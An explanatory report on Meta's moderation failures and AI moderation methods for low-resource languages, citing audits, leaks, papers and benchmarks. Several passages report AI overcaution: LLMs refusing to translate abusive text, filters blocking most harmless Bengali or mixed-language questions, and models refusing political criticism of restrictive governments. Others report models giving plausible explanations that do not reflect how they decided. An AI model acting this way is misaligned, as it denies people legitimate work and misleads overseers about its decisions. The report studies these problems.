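In the other cases, Facebook mostly removed too little, but during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, it removed too much in one language and too little in another. BSR examined this period for Meta in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, published in September 2022.

BSR found more over-enforcement in Arabic than in Hebrew, relative to the number of users. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Palestinians' posts for violations and largely did not search Israelis' posts. BSR concluded that the missing classifier had contributed to under-enforcement in Hebrew. A classifier that flags too many posts can therefore cause more wrongful removals for a language group than having no classifier.

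Arabic also had many reviewers, but they did not always know the dialect of the posts they reviewed. Meta did not route posts by dialect, so a Palestinian's post could go to someone who knew only a distant dialect. The dialects differ enough that the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) treats the Maghrebi dialects of North Africa as low-resource, alongside Quechua, despite the vast amount of text in standard Arabic.

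The best-known mistake was made by a contractor's employee, who wrongly added "#AlAqsa" to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US government sanctions list. That list included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, a Palestinian armed group. The error hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss police raids on the Al-Aqsa mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Palestinians who wanted to document events also had posts removed and received strikes that reduced the reach of their later posts. BSR judged that this had harmed their freedom of expression and their ability to share information about what was happening to them. It found several cases of unintentional bias at Meta, but no intentional bias.

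Part of the imbalance came from the rules. Meta bans praise of organisations it classes as dangerous, and its list draws on US terrorist designations. Hamas, which governed Gaza, was on the list. People in Gaza could therefore break this rule far more easily in ordinary political talk than people in Israel could. Even a reviewer with perfect Palestinian Arabic would have had to apply it.

Meta committed to act on 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech in 2022. In October 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was not using the classifier on Instagram comments at the start of the next war because it had too little data for it to work properly there.

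### What more language capacity would not have changed

A shortage of reviewers explains much of what went wrong in Sri Lanka and in the early years in Myanmar, where nobody competent was reading the posts. The lack of a working classifier explains much of the gap in Hebrew moderation and part of the gap in Ethiopia. In each case, Meta could have bought or built something that would have helped.

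Other failures came from decisions that Meta's staff made after reading and understanding the content. Facebook could identify Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of Myanmar's army, without more Burmese speakers, but it banned him only in August 2018, a year after the campaign against the Rohingya began and on the day the UN investigators published their main findings.

India is the clearest test, because in several reported cases nobody disputes that the company understood the material. T. Raja Singh, a state legislator from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had said that Rohingya immigrants should be shot and had threatened to demolish mosques. By March 2020, Facebook employees had concluded that he had broken the hate speech rules and also qualified as dangerous, so he should have lost his account. In August 2020, Newley Purnell and Jeff Horwitz reported in *The Wall Street Journal*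 (*Facebook's Hate-Speech Rules Collide With Indian Politics*) that the account was still up. According to current and former employees, Ankhi Das, then Facebook's head of public policy in India, had opposed applying the rules to Singh and at least three other Hindu nationalist individuals or groups. They said she had told staff that punishing BJP politicians would damage the company's business in India.

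Facebook confirmed that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, but said this was not the only factor in its decision. Singh said others had run the pages in his name. Facebook banned him in September 2020, within weeks of the article, when the case had drawn more publicity but the company's language capacity had not changed.

The same newspaper reported in December 2020 that Facebook's safety team had also wanted to act against Bajrang Dal, a militant Hindu nationalist group, but that the security team had warned that a ban might harm the company's business and lead to attacks on its staff in India. Neither concern was about Hindi. Sophie Zhang, a former data scientist at the company, described a case that did not involve reading posts. She told *The Guardian* in 2021 that Facebook had been about to remove a network of fake accounts, but that the removal stalled after the company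 found that one belonged to, or was close to, a BJP member of parliament. Facebook disputed her claims.

These reports come largely from employees who disagreed with the decisions, and they cover a handful of prominent cases. They say little about the millions of posts by ordinary users in Indian languages, where the usual shortages did matter. One of the documents that Haugen took, an internal study of anti-Muslim content in India, gives both explanations. Its authors wrote that much of this content escaped detection because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. They also wrote that nobody had nominated the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP emerged, for designation as dangerous, because of "political sensitivities". New classifiers could have fixed only the first problem. (Facebook said it had introduced hate speech classifiers in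 Hindi in 2018 and in Bengali in 2020.)

Priorities also determined how large the shortages were. According to the leaked documents, the United States received 87% of Facebook's global budget for time spent classifying misinformation, though North Americans were only about a tenth of its daily users. Global Partners Digital's *Marginalised languages and the content moderation challenge* also cites the 87% figure. Facebook called it incomplete because it left out outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. But the imbalance fits what others have found. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, an article focused on Africa, links the neglect of such regions to companies' view of them as marginal for profit. The *Series Editor's Preface* to Janny Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* also links platforms' lower investment in moderation for speakers of minority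 languages to a profit-first approach.

Better moderation would have been expensive, but a company like Twitter could have afforded it. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets across eight languages would have cost Twitter 7.9% of its global revenue. They assumed a more labour-intensive process than platforms probably use, so the real cost might be lower. Moderating a small language costs less, but that language also brings in less revenue.

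Software that made each new language cheaper to moderate would have mattered most for languages like Sinhala, which in 2018 had millions of speakers and hardly any reviewers. It would have made less difference to Raja Singh's account, because Facebook's own staff had already judged that it broke the rules.

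## How can an AI model moderate a language it has few examples of?

Moderating a post in Sinhala requires knowing what the rule forbids and what the post means. A Sinhala classifier learns both from the same labelled posts, so it learns neither where labels are missing. Newer methods draw on other sources, such as examples in other languages, a translator, or a written rule combined with what a general model has learned of the language.

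### A classifier for one language

After the fighting of May 2021, Meta launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew (Meta, 2022). A classifier like this can learn local insults and misspellings if they appear in the posts that reviewers have labelled, but it may do badly on other kinds of text, even in the same language.

The labels take a long time to produce. Liu, Lu and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe the company's process in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025). Policy staff label a few hundred posts to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. Those reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need several rounds of correction. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. A company that relied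 on this method would have to repeat the work for each language and each rule, and again when slang changed.

### A classifier that works across languages

A multilingual classifier learns from languages with many labelled examples and applies what it has learned to languages with few or none. It relies on an encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, even when they are in different languages. A classifier that has learned which numbers go with threats in English can therefore recognise a threat in Swahili if the encoder gives it similar numbers.

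Researchers at Meta built such a classifier, OmniTOX, to detect "toxic" sentences, which contain profanity or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that covers more than 1,600 languages and a classifier so small that it trains in about five minutes. The researchers trained the classifier on 60,194 labelled sentences in 30 languages, with about 40% of the sentences in English or Spanish.

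Researchers measured how often the classifier scored a randomly chosen toxic sentence above a harmless one. Random guessing would do so half the time. An early version averaged 85% when trained on all 30 languages and 82% when trained only on English and Spanish, so labels in the other 28 languages added surprisingly little.

The researchers describe OmniTOX as serving 1,600 languages, but they tested it in only 30 and acknowledge that its performance in the rest is unvalidated. They also warn that the English and Spanish examples may bias it towards Western ideas of what is toxic, and that the encoder was not trained to preserve distinctions that matter for toxicity. The encoder might therefore give very similar numbers to a neutral name for an ethnic group and a slur for that group.

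### Translation into English

Another option is to translate the post and run an English classifier on the result. This requires a good translator but no labeled examples in the original language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta researchers, compared this approach with others in 17 languages. When the best available classifier for the original language had trained on a different kind of text from the test posts, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat it in 13 of 16 languages. When the original-language classifier had trained on the same kind of text, translation won in only three of seven.

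Translation helped more in languages with more text online and better translators. It therefore helps least in the languages that most need an alternative to labeled examples, and the researchers warn that it could widen the gap between languages.

Moderation is easier than ordinary translation in one way, because the system only has to read the language. Alastruey and colleagues found that many models can interpret languages they cannot write. They estimate that their work raised the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" from about 200 to more than 400. Reaching 98% of connected speakers would take about 450 languages if bilingual people count under each of their languages, so Meta's claim is at least technically plausible. But those 400 or so languages are not necessarily the ones with the most speakers, and a model that understands a language well enough to translate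 it may still moderate it poorly.

One mistranslated word can reverse a moderation decision. In April 2021, a Facebook user posted in Burmese that tax revenue should go to legislators who opposed Myanmar's military coup. The post, which had about half a million views, also swore about Chinese policy in Hong Kong. According to Engadget's *Oversight Board orders a post criticizing the Myanmar coup to be restored*, Facebook's translation led four reviewers to mistake the post for an attack on Chinese people, and Facebook removed it. In its *Myanmar bot* decision, the Oversight Board overturned the removal because the post targeted the Chinese state.

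Automatic measures of translation quality can miss this kind of error. In an example from Alastruey and colleagues, a system translated a Swedish sentence about cucumbers as one about tomatoes. The measures penalised the mistake too little because nearly everything else was right.

Some words also have no English equivalent. Meta removed a Kenyan comment that called a politician's Kikuyu supporters "tugeges" because it considered the word a slur, which it translates as "retarded Kikuyu" (Meta, 2025). An English classifier given this translation would be judging Meta's interpretation of the word, and could not tell whether Kenyans also use it as a milder political jibe.

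LLMs can also translate, but their safety training sometimes makes them refuse to translate abusive text, which a moderation system needs to read. In *Translate, then Detect*, further training on translation reduced refusals in every language tested.

### A large language model with the written rule

The newest method gives an LLM the policy and the post together. In Liu and colleagues' version, the prompt also contains an instruction and can include the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through the policy step by step and answers whether the post breaks it, with a probability. Other software acts if the probability is above a chosen threshold.

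This method can extend coverage quickly because the rule is in the prompt and the model has already learned the language from its general training. Engineers can write a rule once, in English, and apply it to posts in any language the model reads. When the policy changes, they edit the prompt instead of relabelling thousands of posts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this as eliminating the need for extensive manual annotation. The method probably explains how Meta could go so far beyond 80 languages in a single step. However, it also allows a company to add a language without anyone having checked the results in that language.

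Checking the system's accuracy still requires labelled posts. Liu and colleagues used them to set the threshold so that the system reaches a target such as 90% precision. A threshold that achieves this in English might produce many more wrongful removals in Sinhala, and Meta could find out only by having people label Sinhala posts.

A small number of labels can also improve the model itself. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers about each post and training favours the ones that score best. The score depended on whether the answer matched the expert's label and on its reasoning, length and format. On three moderation tasks drawn from Meta's products, a few hundred examples with this method often worked as well as tens of thousands with ordinary training. In one experiment, 61 carefully selected posts gave about the same result as 677.

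If that holds within a single language, a small team, once trained, could label enough posts in weeks. But the study doesn't report results by language or identify the three tasks. It also used small versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the results may not apply to the models Meta uses for moderation.

Turk (2026) points out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written rule does not fully control how an LLM applies it. The model's explanation also may not show how it reached its decision. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct labels, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some models that they had first trained on worked examples gave plausible reasons that fitted the expected answer but had no basis in the policy. A reviewer who can't read the post should therefore not trust a decision just because the explanation sounds sensible.

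The models' probabilities were also often close to zero or one. Meta has promised to require much higher confidence before removing posts, but raising the threshold from 80% to 95% changes little if the model gives a probability of 99% even when it is wrong. Averaging the probability over about four separate attempts helped, but it multiplies the computing work.

*Translate, then Detect*, by contrast, found that an LLM judging the original posts did worse than an English classifier judging translations in most of the low-resource languages tested. The LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

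### One post, read in two ways

Suppose a student in Delhi writes: "Proud chamar hoon. Kal fest mein hamara band aag laga dega!" The post mixes Hindi with three English words and spells the Hindi in Latin letters. It means "I'm a proud Chamar. Our band will bring the house down at the fest tomorrow!"

Chamar is the name of a Dalit caste, one of the groups that India's caste system treated as untouchable. People outside the caste use the name as an insult, but some members have reclaimed it. Meta allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, so this invented post should stay up.

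A system that translates first has to identify the language. If it chooses English because of the Latin letters and the words "proud", "fest" and "band", it skips the translation, and the English classifier gets a sentence it mostly cannot process. If it correctly chooses Hindi, at least three things can still go wrong.

| In the post | What it means here | Possible mistranslation | What an LLM reading the original must work out |
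|---|---|---|---|
| "chamar" | the writer's own caste | "cobbler", after the caste's traditional leather work | that "hoon" means "I am", so the exception for self-reference applies |
| "aag laga dega" | will be a sensation | "will start a fire" | that this is an idiom |
| "band" | a group of musicians | "strike" or "shutdown" | that a band suits a student festival better than a strike |

The last confusion comes from writing Hindi in Latin letters. In Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, the word for a music group is बैंड and the word for a strike is बंद, but people may write both as "band".

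In the worst case, the English classifier receives "I am a proud cobbler. Our strike will start a fire at the fest tomorrow" and could well flag it as an arson threat. The translation has also replaced the caste name "chamar" with "cobbler". That does no harm here, but it would hide the insult in a post that used "chamar" to abuse someone.

An LLM reading the original can connect "proud" and "hoon" with the caste name, apply the exception in the rule, and look at the student's earlier posts about the band. A current model would probably get this post right, because there is plenty of Hindi in Latin letters online. In a language with much less text, the idiom might not appear in the LLM's training data, and the LLM could read it as literally as a translator would. A reviewer who doesn't know the language would then have no English translation to help them spot the mistake.

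Neither method can always identify who is speaking. If someone outside the caste posted the same first sentence as mockery, the exception would not apply.

Meta has made mistakes of this kind. Its *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that the company wrongly removed, including an Indian video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary, and a video in which a gay man in Berlin used a Turkish slur for himself. According to the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026), Meta restored all five after the users appealed and the Board raised the cases. Meta does not say whether people or software removed the posts. One of the five was a rap battle in English, so having plenty of training text does not prevent such errors.

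Training a system specifically to recognise reclaimed slurs is difficult because there are few examples. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), which describes a system for finding reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, reports limited data even for those three languages. Examples in one language may also be of little use in another, since people reclaim slurs differently in different cultures.

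### Limits in the text itself

General models learn some languages much better than others. FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, has 605 million documents in Russian and about 280,000 in Amharic, according to *Translate, then Detect*. Alastruey and colleagues note that the large multilingual collections also contain too much formal and religious writing and too little dialect and everyday speech. A model can therefore do badly on Facebook comments in a language even if it handles the Bible well in that language.

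The researchers' main system translated into English less well from languages with fewer resources. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, it scored 65 for high-resource languages, 39 for low-resource ones and 28 for those with very few resources.

Some languages also take more computation to process. An LLM breaks text into tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often one token, while a word in a script that the vocabulary covers poorly may become many. Alastruey and colleagues needed an average of 80.7 tokens per sentence across 212 languages with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. They doubled the vocabulary and changed how the software splits text, which cut the average to 44.8.

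Each token takes computing power to process, so the average sentence needed about 80% more with the old vocabulary. The difference is probably much smaller when moderating a short post, because the prompt also contains the rule, which is usually far longer than the post. Splitting words into many pieces also makes them harder for a model to interpret. In a controlled test with a small model, the new vocabulary modestly raised the score for translation into English, from 35.9 to 38.7.

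A single language label can cover dialects that differ greatly. *Translate, then Detect* lists 57.8 million documents for Arabic, but its test posts are in Levantine Arabic, and the total doesn't show how much of the text is Levantine.

Meta has begun to separate Arabic dialects in its human review, as BSR had recommended. Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 a system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritised them for the moderators most likely to understand it. This doesn't help with posts that no person reviews. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but has not published before-and-after figures.

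If the system misidentifies a post's language before moderating it, it may choose the wrong classifier or threshold, or send the post to a reviewer who cannot read it. Many machine translators also require a source-language label and accept only languages on a fixed list. When Alastruey and colleagues tested older translators on unlisted languages, they had to enter a related language or, if there was none, a neighbouring one. An LLM can read a post without a language label, which helps considerably with code-mixed posts, but Meta still needs the label to choose a human reviewer or measure accuracy by language.

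### From speech to text

Software has to transcribe a video before any of these methods can judge its words. Meta's Omnilingual ASR transcribes at least 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recognition system had covered before. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) measure the system's character error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra characters for every 100 in the correct transcript.

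The largest model's average error rate was 3.1% for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of training recordings and 18% for the 546 languages with less than 10 hours. Its error rate was below 10% in nearly all the languages in the first group but in only 36% of those in the second.

If 10% of letters were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, nearly half of all six-letter words would contain at least one error. At 18%, about 70% would. Real errors tend to cluster in fewer words, and many are harmless. One model that had never trained on German wrote "vas komt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), which a German speaker would still understand. But software that searches for the exact spelling of a slur would miss a slur misspelled this way.

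The type of recording may matter as much as the language. In one comparison, a version of the system had an error rate of 2.9% on a collection of mainly religious recordings and 20.3% on recordings the team commissioned from native speakers. Part of that gap comes from differences between the two collections' languages. Even so, a Facebook video with music and several people talking at once is probably harder to transcribe than a scripture reading.

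Even a perfect transcript leaves out the tone of voice and the picture, so transcribing a post is not enough to moderate it. A transcript of the restaurant owner's confused answer in Ampara would not have revealed the rumour behind it. If the system also translates the transcript, translation adds its own errors to those from transcription.

### The models behind Meta's system

Meta has published little about the models it uses to moderate posts. The *Financial Times* reported in June that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Google had limited Meta's access to Gemini because it could not supply enough computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). Both articles rely on the *Financial Times*, so they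 do not independently confirm each other.

Meta has not said which model its 98% figure describes, or whether Muse Spark handles the same languages as Gemini. Switching from Gemini to Muse Spark could also change which posts Meta removes, even if its Community Standards stay the same. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that disagreements between models came largely from different interpretations of the same policy, and much less from random variation.

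The models were trained on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If so, they probably had far fewer examples from languages with few reviewers. Meta has not published the number of training examples by language, but with about 1,000 times as many reviewers for Spanish as for Latvian, the number of decisions it has collected in each language probably differs by a similar factor.

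Appeals might make the imbalance worse, because people are less likely to appeal if they cannot read the rules in their own language. A model that learns from the old decisions could also repeat the mistakes in them. Before November 2024, for example, Arabic posts often went to reviewers who did not know the dialect.

The shortage of examples should matter less for some rules than for others. A model can learn from Spanish decisions what counts as selling a firearm and apply that to Latvian posts. But it has to rely on its general training, or on new labels from people who know Latvian, to recognize which Latvian words are insults and when people use them affectionately, because Spanish decisions don't contain that information.

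Meta could commission such labels, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred good ones might help a lot. In a case about emojis used as coded hate speech, the Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* recommended that Meta audit the training data of its automated systems for hateful conduct and update it periodically. If Meta broke that audit down by language, it would learn how many examples its models were trained on in languages such as Sinhala and Tigrinya.

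## How accurate are such systems in low-resource languages?

Researchers outside Meta cannot run its moderation systems, so they test similar models on texts whose correct labels they know. In the larger low-resource languages, such as Indonesian and Swahili, the best models are right most of the time. They do much worse in smaller languages such as Ewe, and few tests include dialects or posts that mix languages.

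Most of the tests report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 100 and is low if either is low. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A system with 91% precision and 45.5% recall has an F1 of about 61, lower than the ordinary average of 68. When a test has several categories, researchers often calculate F1 for each and average the results.

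### Hateful tweets in 15 African languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages, including Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. Several native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label. The study then compared small classifiers trained on thousands of these tweets with LLMs that received only definitions of the three categories or up to 20 labelled examples.

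The best classifier averaged an F1 of 78. The best LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, averaged about 62 with definitions alone and about 71 with 20 examples. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 37 with definitions alone and 57 with 20 examples. Scores differed widely between languages, as these results from a single run show.

| Language | Classifier, all categories | GPT-4o with 20 examples, all categories | Classifier, hateful tweets only | GPT-4o, hateful tweets only |
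|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 90 | 83 | 88 | 80 |
| Xhosa | 82 | 58 | 72 | 38 |
| Hausa | 78 | 59 | 73 | 41 |
| Amharic | 76 | 66 | 78 | 68 |
| Tigrinya | 74 | 56 | 85 | 64 |
| Somali | 61 | 63 | 33 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 59 | 71 | 12 | 53 |

The classifier did better than GPT-4o in most languages, often by a wide margin, but GPT-4o did much better in Yoruba, where the collection contains only 150 hateful tweets. A shortage of labels alone does not explain this, because Zulu has only 147 and the classifier still beat GPT-4o by 80 to 68 on hateful tweets. An F1 of 53 in Yoruba still means a lot of mistakes, and the figure is rough because there are so few hateful tweets to test on.

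Giving GPT-4o 20 example tweets raised its score in Twi, a language of Ghana, from 53 to 76, but in Hausa only from 57 to 58. One possible reason for the small gain in Hausa is that some words change meaning by region. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, and 20 tweets can't cover many such cases.

The team did not test English, so its results don't show how much less accurate the systems are in these languages than in English. The classifiers' advantage isn't limited to African languages. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites an evaluation on 16 sets of texts in which trained classifiers beat prompted LLMs on most tasks. Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, because the risk of wrongful removals is high.

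### Applying a written rule

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Meta's newer method because it gives the model a written rule along with the text. It started with questions written by health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned these into rules for how a chatbot should behave in those countries. Other LLMs then wrote conversations in which a chatbot either followed the rules or broke at least one, so the labels reflect what the LLMs were told to write, not human judgments. Google Translate translated everything into ten African languages.

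The team tested 15 models on this material. Some were general LLMs, and others were "guardian" models trained specifically to detect unsafe content. These are the F1 scores for six of the 15.

| Model | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversations | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (general, from Meta) | 99 | 88 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general) | 98 | 83 | 81 |
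| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guardian) | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| CultureGuard (guardian) | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| PolyGuard (guardian) | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| NeMoGuard (guardian) | 37 | 2 | 1 |

The best model lost 11 points when the conversations were in African languages and the rules stayed in English. Eleven of the 15 models did better with English rules than with translated ones. This is mildly encouraging for a company that writes its rules once, in English, but the translated rules may have done worse only because Google Translate garbled some of them.

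With rules written in English, the error rate was 19% in Swahili and 41% in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. With translated rules, it reached 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, the main language of Malawi. Random guessing between "follows the rules" and "breaks them" would be wrong 50% of the time. The Nyanja figure is uncertain because only 39 test items in that language passed the quality checks.

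Translation errors probably account for part of the gap from English. Only four native speakers checked the translations, each reviewing just 20 items in a different language. But the averages may also overstate how well the models perform. The team dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because almost none of its translations were usable, and models that translate a language badly will probably moderate it badly too.

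Training a model specifically for moderation doesn't reliably help. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 52 when everything was in an African language, while the general model it was built from scored 65. The 20-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher than its general counterpart. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that a moderation model trained on English data generally did worse in other languages than before the training. It still recognised harmless posts almost perfectly in every language, so the decline came mostly from missed hate speech. If Meta trains its models mainly on decisions about posts in large languages, they could have the same problem.

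### Where the best models do well

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested hate speech detection in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and also used an earlier test in four languages of Singapore. The test sentences are short and come from templates, such as a threat with a blank for the name of a group. Translators adapted them with the help of LLMs, and the team kept only sentences that three native speakers all labelled the same way.

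| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Malay | Mandarin | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89 | 83 | 80 | 88 | 86 | 83 | 83 | 86 |
| Google Gemini | 85 | 79 | 76 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 81 |
| Llama 8B | 65 | 59 | 69 | 72 | 66 | 62 | 74 | 59 |

Stronger models seem to perform better overall and more evenly across languages. The strongest model, o3, scored higher in Tamil than in Mandarin or Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. Llama 8B, a small Meta model, scored 15 points lower in Tamil than in Singlish. The test did not include standard English, so Singlish is the closest substitute.

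Even good models often flagged posts that quoted hateful words to condemn them or that negated a hateful statement, though they handled open threats and slurs well. On a real platform, the people who write such posts are often the targets of the hatred or their defenders. The test leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, both of which have caused Meta trouble.

According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Recognising that a text is about politics is much easier than deciding whether it incites hatred, but a model must be able to do the first to do the second.

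*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a competition in which the best system for Bodo, a small language of north-east India, reached an F1 of 85, against 81 for English. The human labellers had agreed with each other far more often about the Bodo posts, so the Bodo test may have been easier. The paper also reports that WildGuard, a safety filter developed for English, scored 79 in Singlish but 2 in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial product, fell from 67 in Singlish to 0.06 in Chinese, which is not a low-resource language. Filters like these can run on Tamil posts without any error message, so a company could take the lack of flags as a sign that the posts are harmless.

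### Gaps in the tests

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets of test material from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them about safety. Only seven of the 27 focused on low-resource languages, and 18 did not account for dialect or code-mixing. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) also notes that most safety tests contain no mixed-language text, so most would have had nothing like the invented post by the student in Delhi.

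Only five of the 27 systematically measured how often a model rejects harmless text. In one of these, a filter that treats statistically unusual text as a possible attack blocked 87% of harmless questions in Bengali and 98% of harmless questions that mixed languages. The filter would have scored well on a test that counted only missed attacks. Meta has no obvious reason to use this kind of filter on posts, but the result shows how a system can treat unfamiliar language as dangerous.

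The tests are also weak evidence of how well live moderation works. Mustafa and Wu found one test set that a company had used in production. The test sets that best reflected local culture were mostly academic projects with no link to a working platform.

### What users and moderators describe

Interviews and surveys can reveal problems that test sentences miss. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports on an 18-month study of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. The researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed users, moderators, activists and company staff. The research covers several platforms and predates Meta's March announcement.

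Users in all four groups complained about hate speech and inconsistent moderation. Many also worried about wrongful removals, especially speakers of Tamil and Quechua, who were more likely than the others to believe companies wanted to silence them. *Lost in Translation* (Iyer, 2025) summarises the earlier reports as finding that, in the Maghrebi and Kiswahili cases, inaccurate moderation had suppressed speech and made users lose trust in platforms.

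Moderators told the researchers that they often had to judge posts in dialects other than their own, and that this led to many mistakes. In the Maghreb, for example, the same word can have different connotations in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Kiswahili also varies between Kenya and Tanzania. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, gives moderators posts in their native language, and its users seemed largely satisfied. The researchers were unsure whether a much larger company could do the same.

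Tamil has about 80 million speakers, an active community of language researchers and a state government in India that has paid to digitise it, so a shortage of speakers or expertise can't explain why it is poorly moderated. Moderating Tamil is difficult partly because of its regional variation and its political history in Sri Lanka. The experts whom Elswah and colleagues interviewed across the four regions also often felt that companies ignored their work.

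Quechua, a group of related languages with about 10 million speakers in the Andes, had too little enforcement rather than too much. Some users wrote in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that nobody moderated it. To avoid removal, users of the other languages changed letters, replaced words with emojis or added unrelated pictures. A model that passes a test in standard spelling may fail on posts like these, whether the users are spreading hatred or trying to discuss it.

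None of this evidence gives an error rate. Frequent users who agree to answer a survey about moderation may have had more trouble with it than most users, and a user whose post gets little attention can't easily tell whether a platform has hidden it or readers weren't interested. The moderators' accounts are stronger evidence because the moderators know which dialects they were asked to read.

### Would more data close the gap?

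Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) argue in *Think Outside the Data* that a shortage of data is only part of the problem. They interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages, including four who had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

Some of the experts' objections concern the software's design. In Tamil and Quechua, speakers can build thousands of words from one root by adding endings, while English words change little. Programs that cut words down to a root often make mistakes in such languages. One program reduced a Tamil word for "nipples", common in sexual harassment, to a root meaning "sprout", and the classifier missed the abuse. Language detectors also often mislabel Tamil or Arabic written in Latin letters as English.

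Other objections concern the kind of data companies use. Researchers who work on Quechua said that companies relied on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which contain few of the insults people use on Facebook. Language also changes faster than most data sets, and old posts do not help a model to recognise new terms. During the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, people used "madoadoa", Swahili for "spots", to incite hatred against other ethnic groups. By 2022, according to a researcher in Tanzania, they had switched to "sipangwi", meaning "I am not told what to do", from a popular song.

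Outside researchers can no longer easily fill this gap, because Meta, X and Reddit have restricted access to their users' posts. Small local companies said that large ones were interested in their tools and data only if these were free. A former Meta employee said that its safety team had prioritized the United States because most of the revenue came from Western markets. Shahid and colleagues see these choices as a continuation of colonial inequality. The practical complaints could be valid even if that explanation is wrong, since a company that simply followed its revenue would make the same choices.

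The objections to these systems' design are now somewhat weaker. Current LLMs don't cut words down to roots as older programs did, although they still split words from under-served languages into too many pieces. More data also helps in some cases. Ng and colleagues trained nine smaller models on up to 5,000 labelled posts per data set. This raised the Tagalog scores of eight models, one by almost 16 points, but lowered the Mandarin scores of seven. The researchers think the Mandarin scores fell because the test contained disguised spellings that were missing from the training posts. A few thousand labelled posts can therefore improve accuracy a lot, provided that they resemble what people are writing now.

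### Will the models write political criticism?

A model can process a language well and still treat some political speech as dangerous. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) compared how ten LLMs from six companies responded to requests about governments that punish criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and governments that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

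The Board used seven requests: two for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for material justifying or joking about violence. It made each request about four targets in each place, such as the head of state and the government as a whole, and repeated it five times, which produced 13,524 usable answers. People labelled a sample of the answers as refusals or not. Software labelled the rest, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

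The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive governments and 14% about the permissive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the requests about restrictive governments and none about permissive ones. It would write a flyer against the president of Turkey, but not against the president of China or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so LLMs don't inevitably refuse them.

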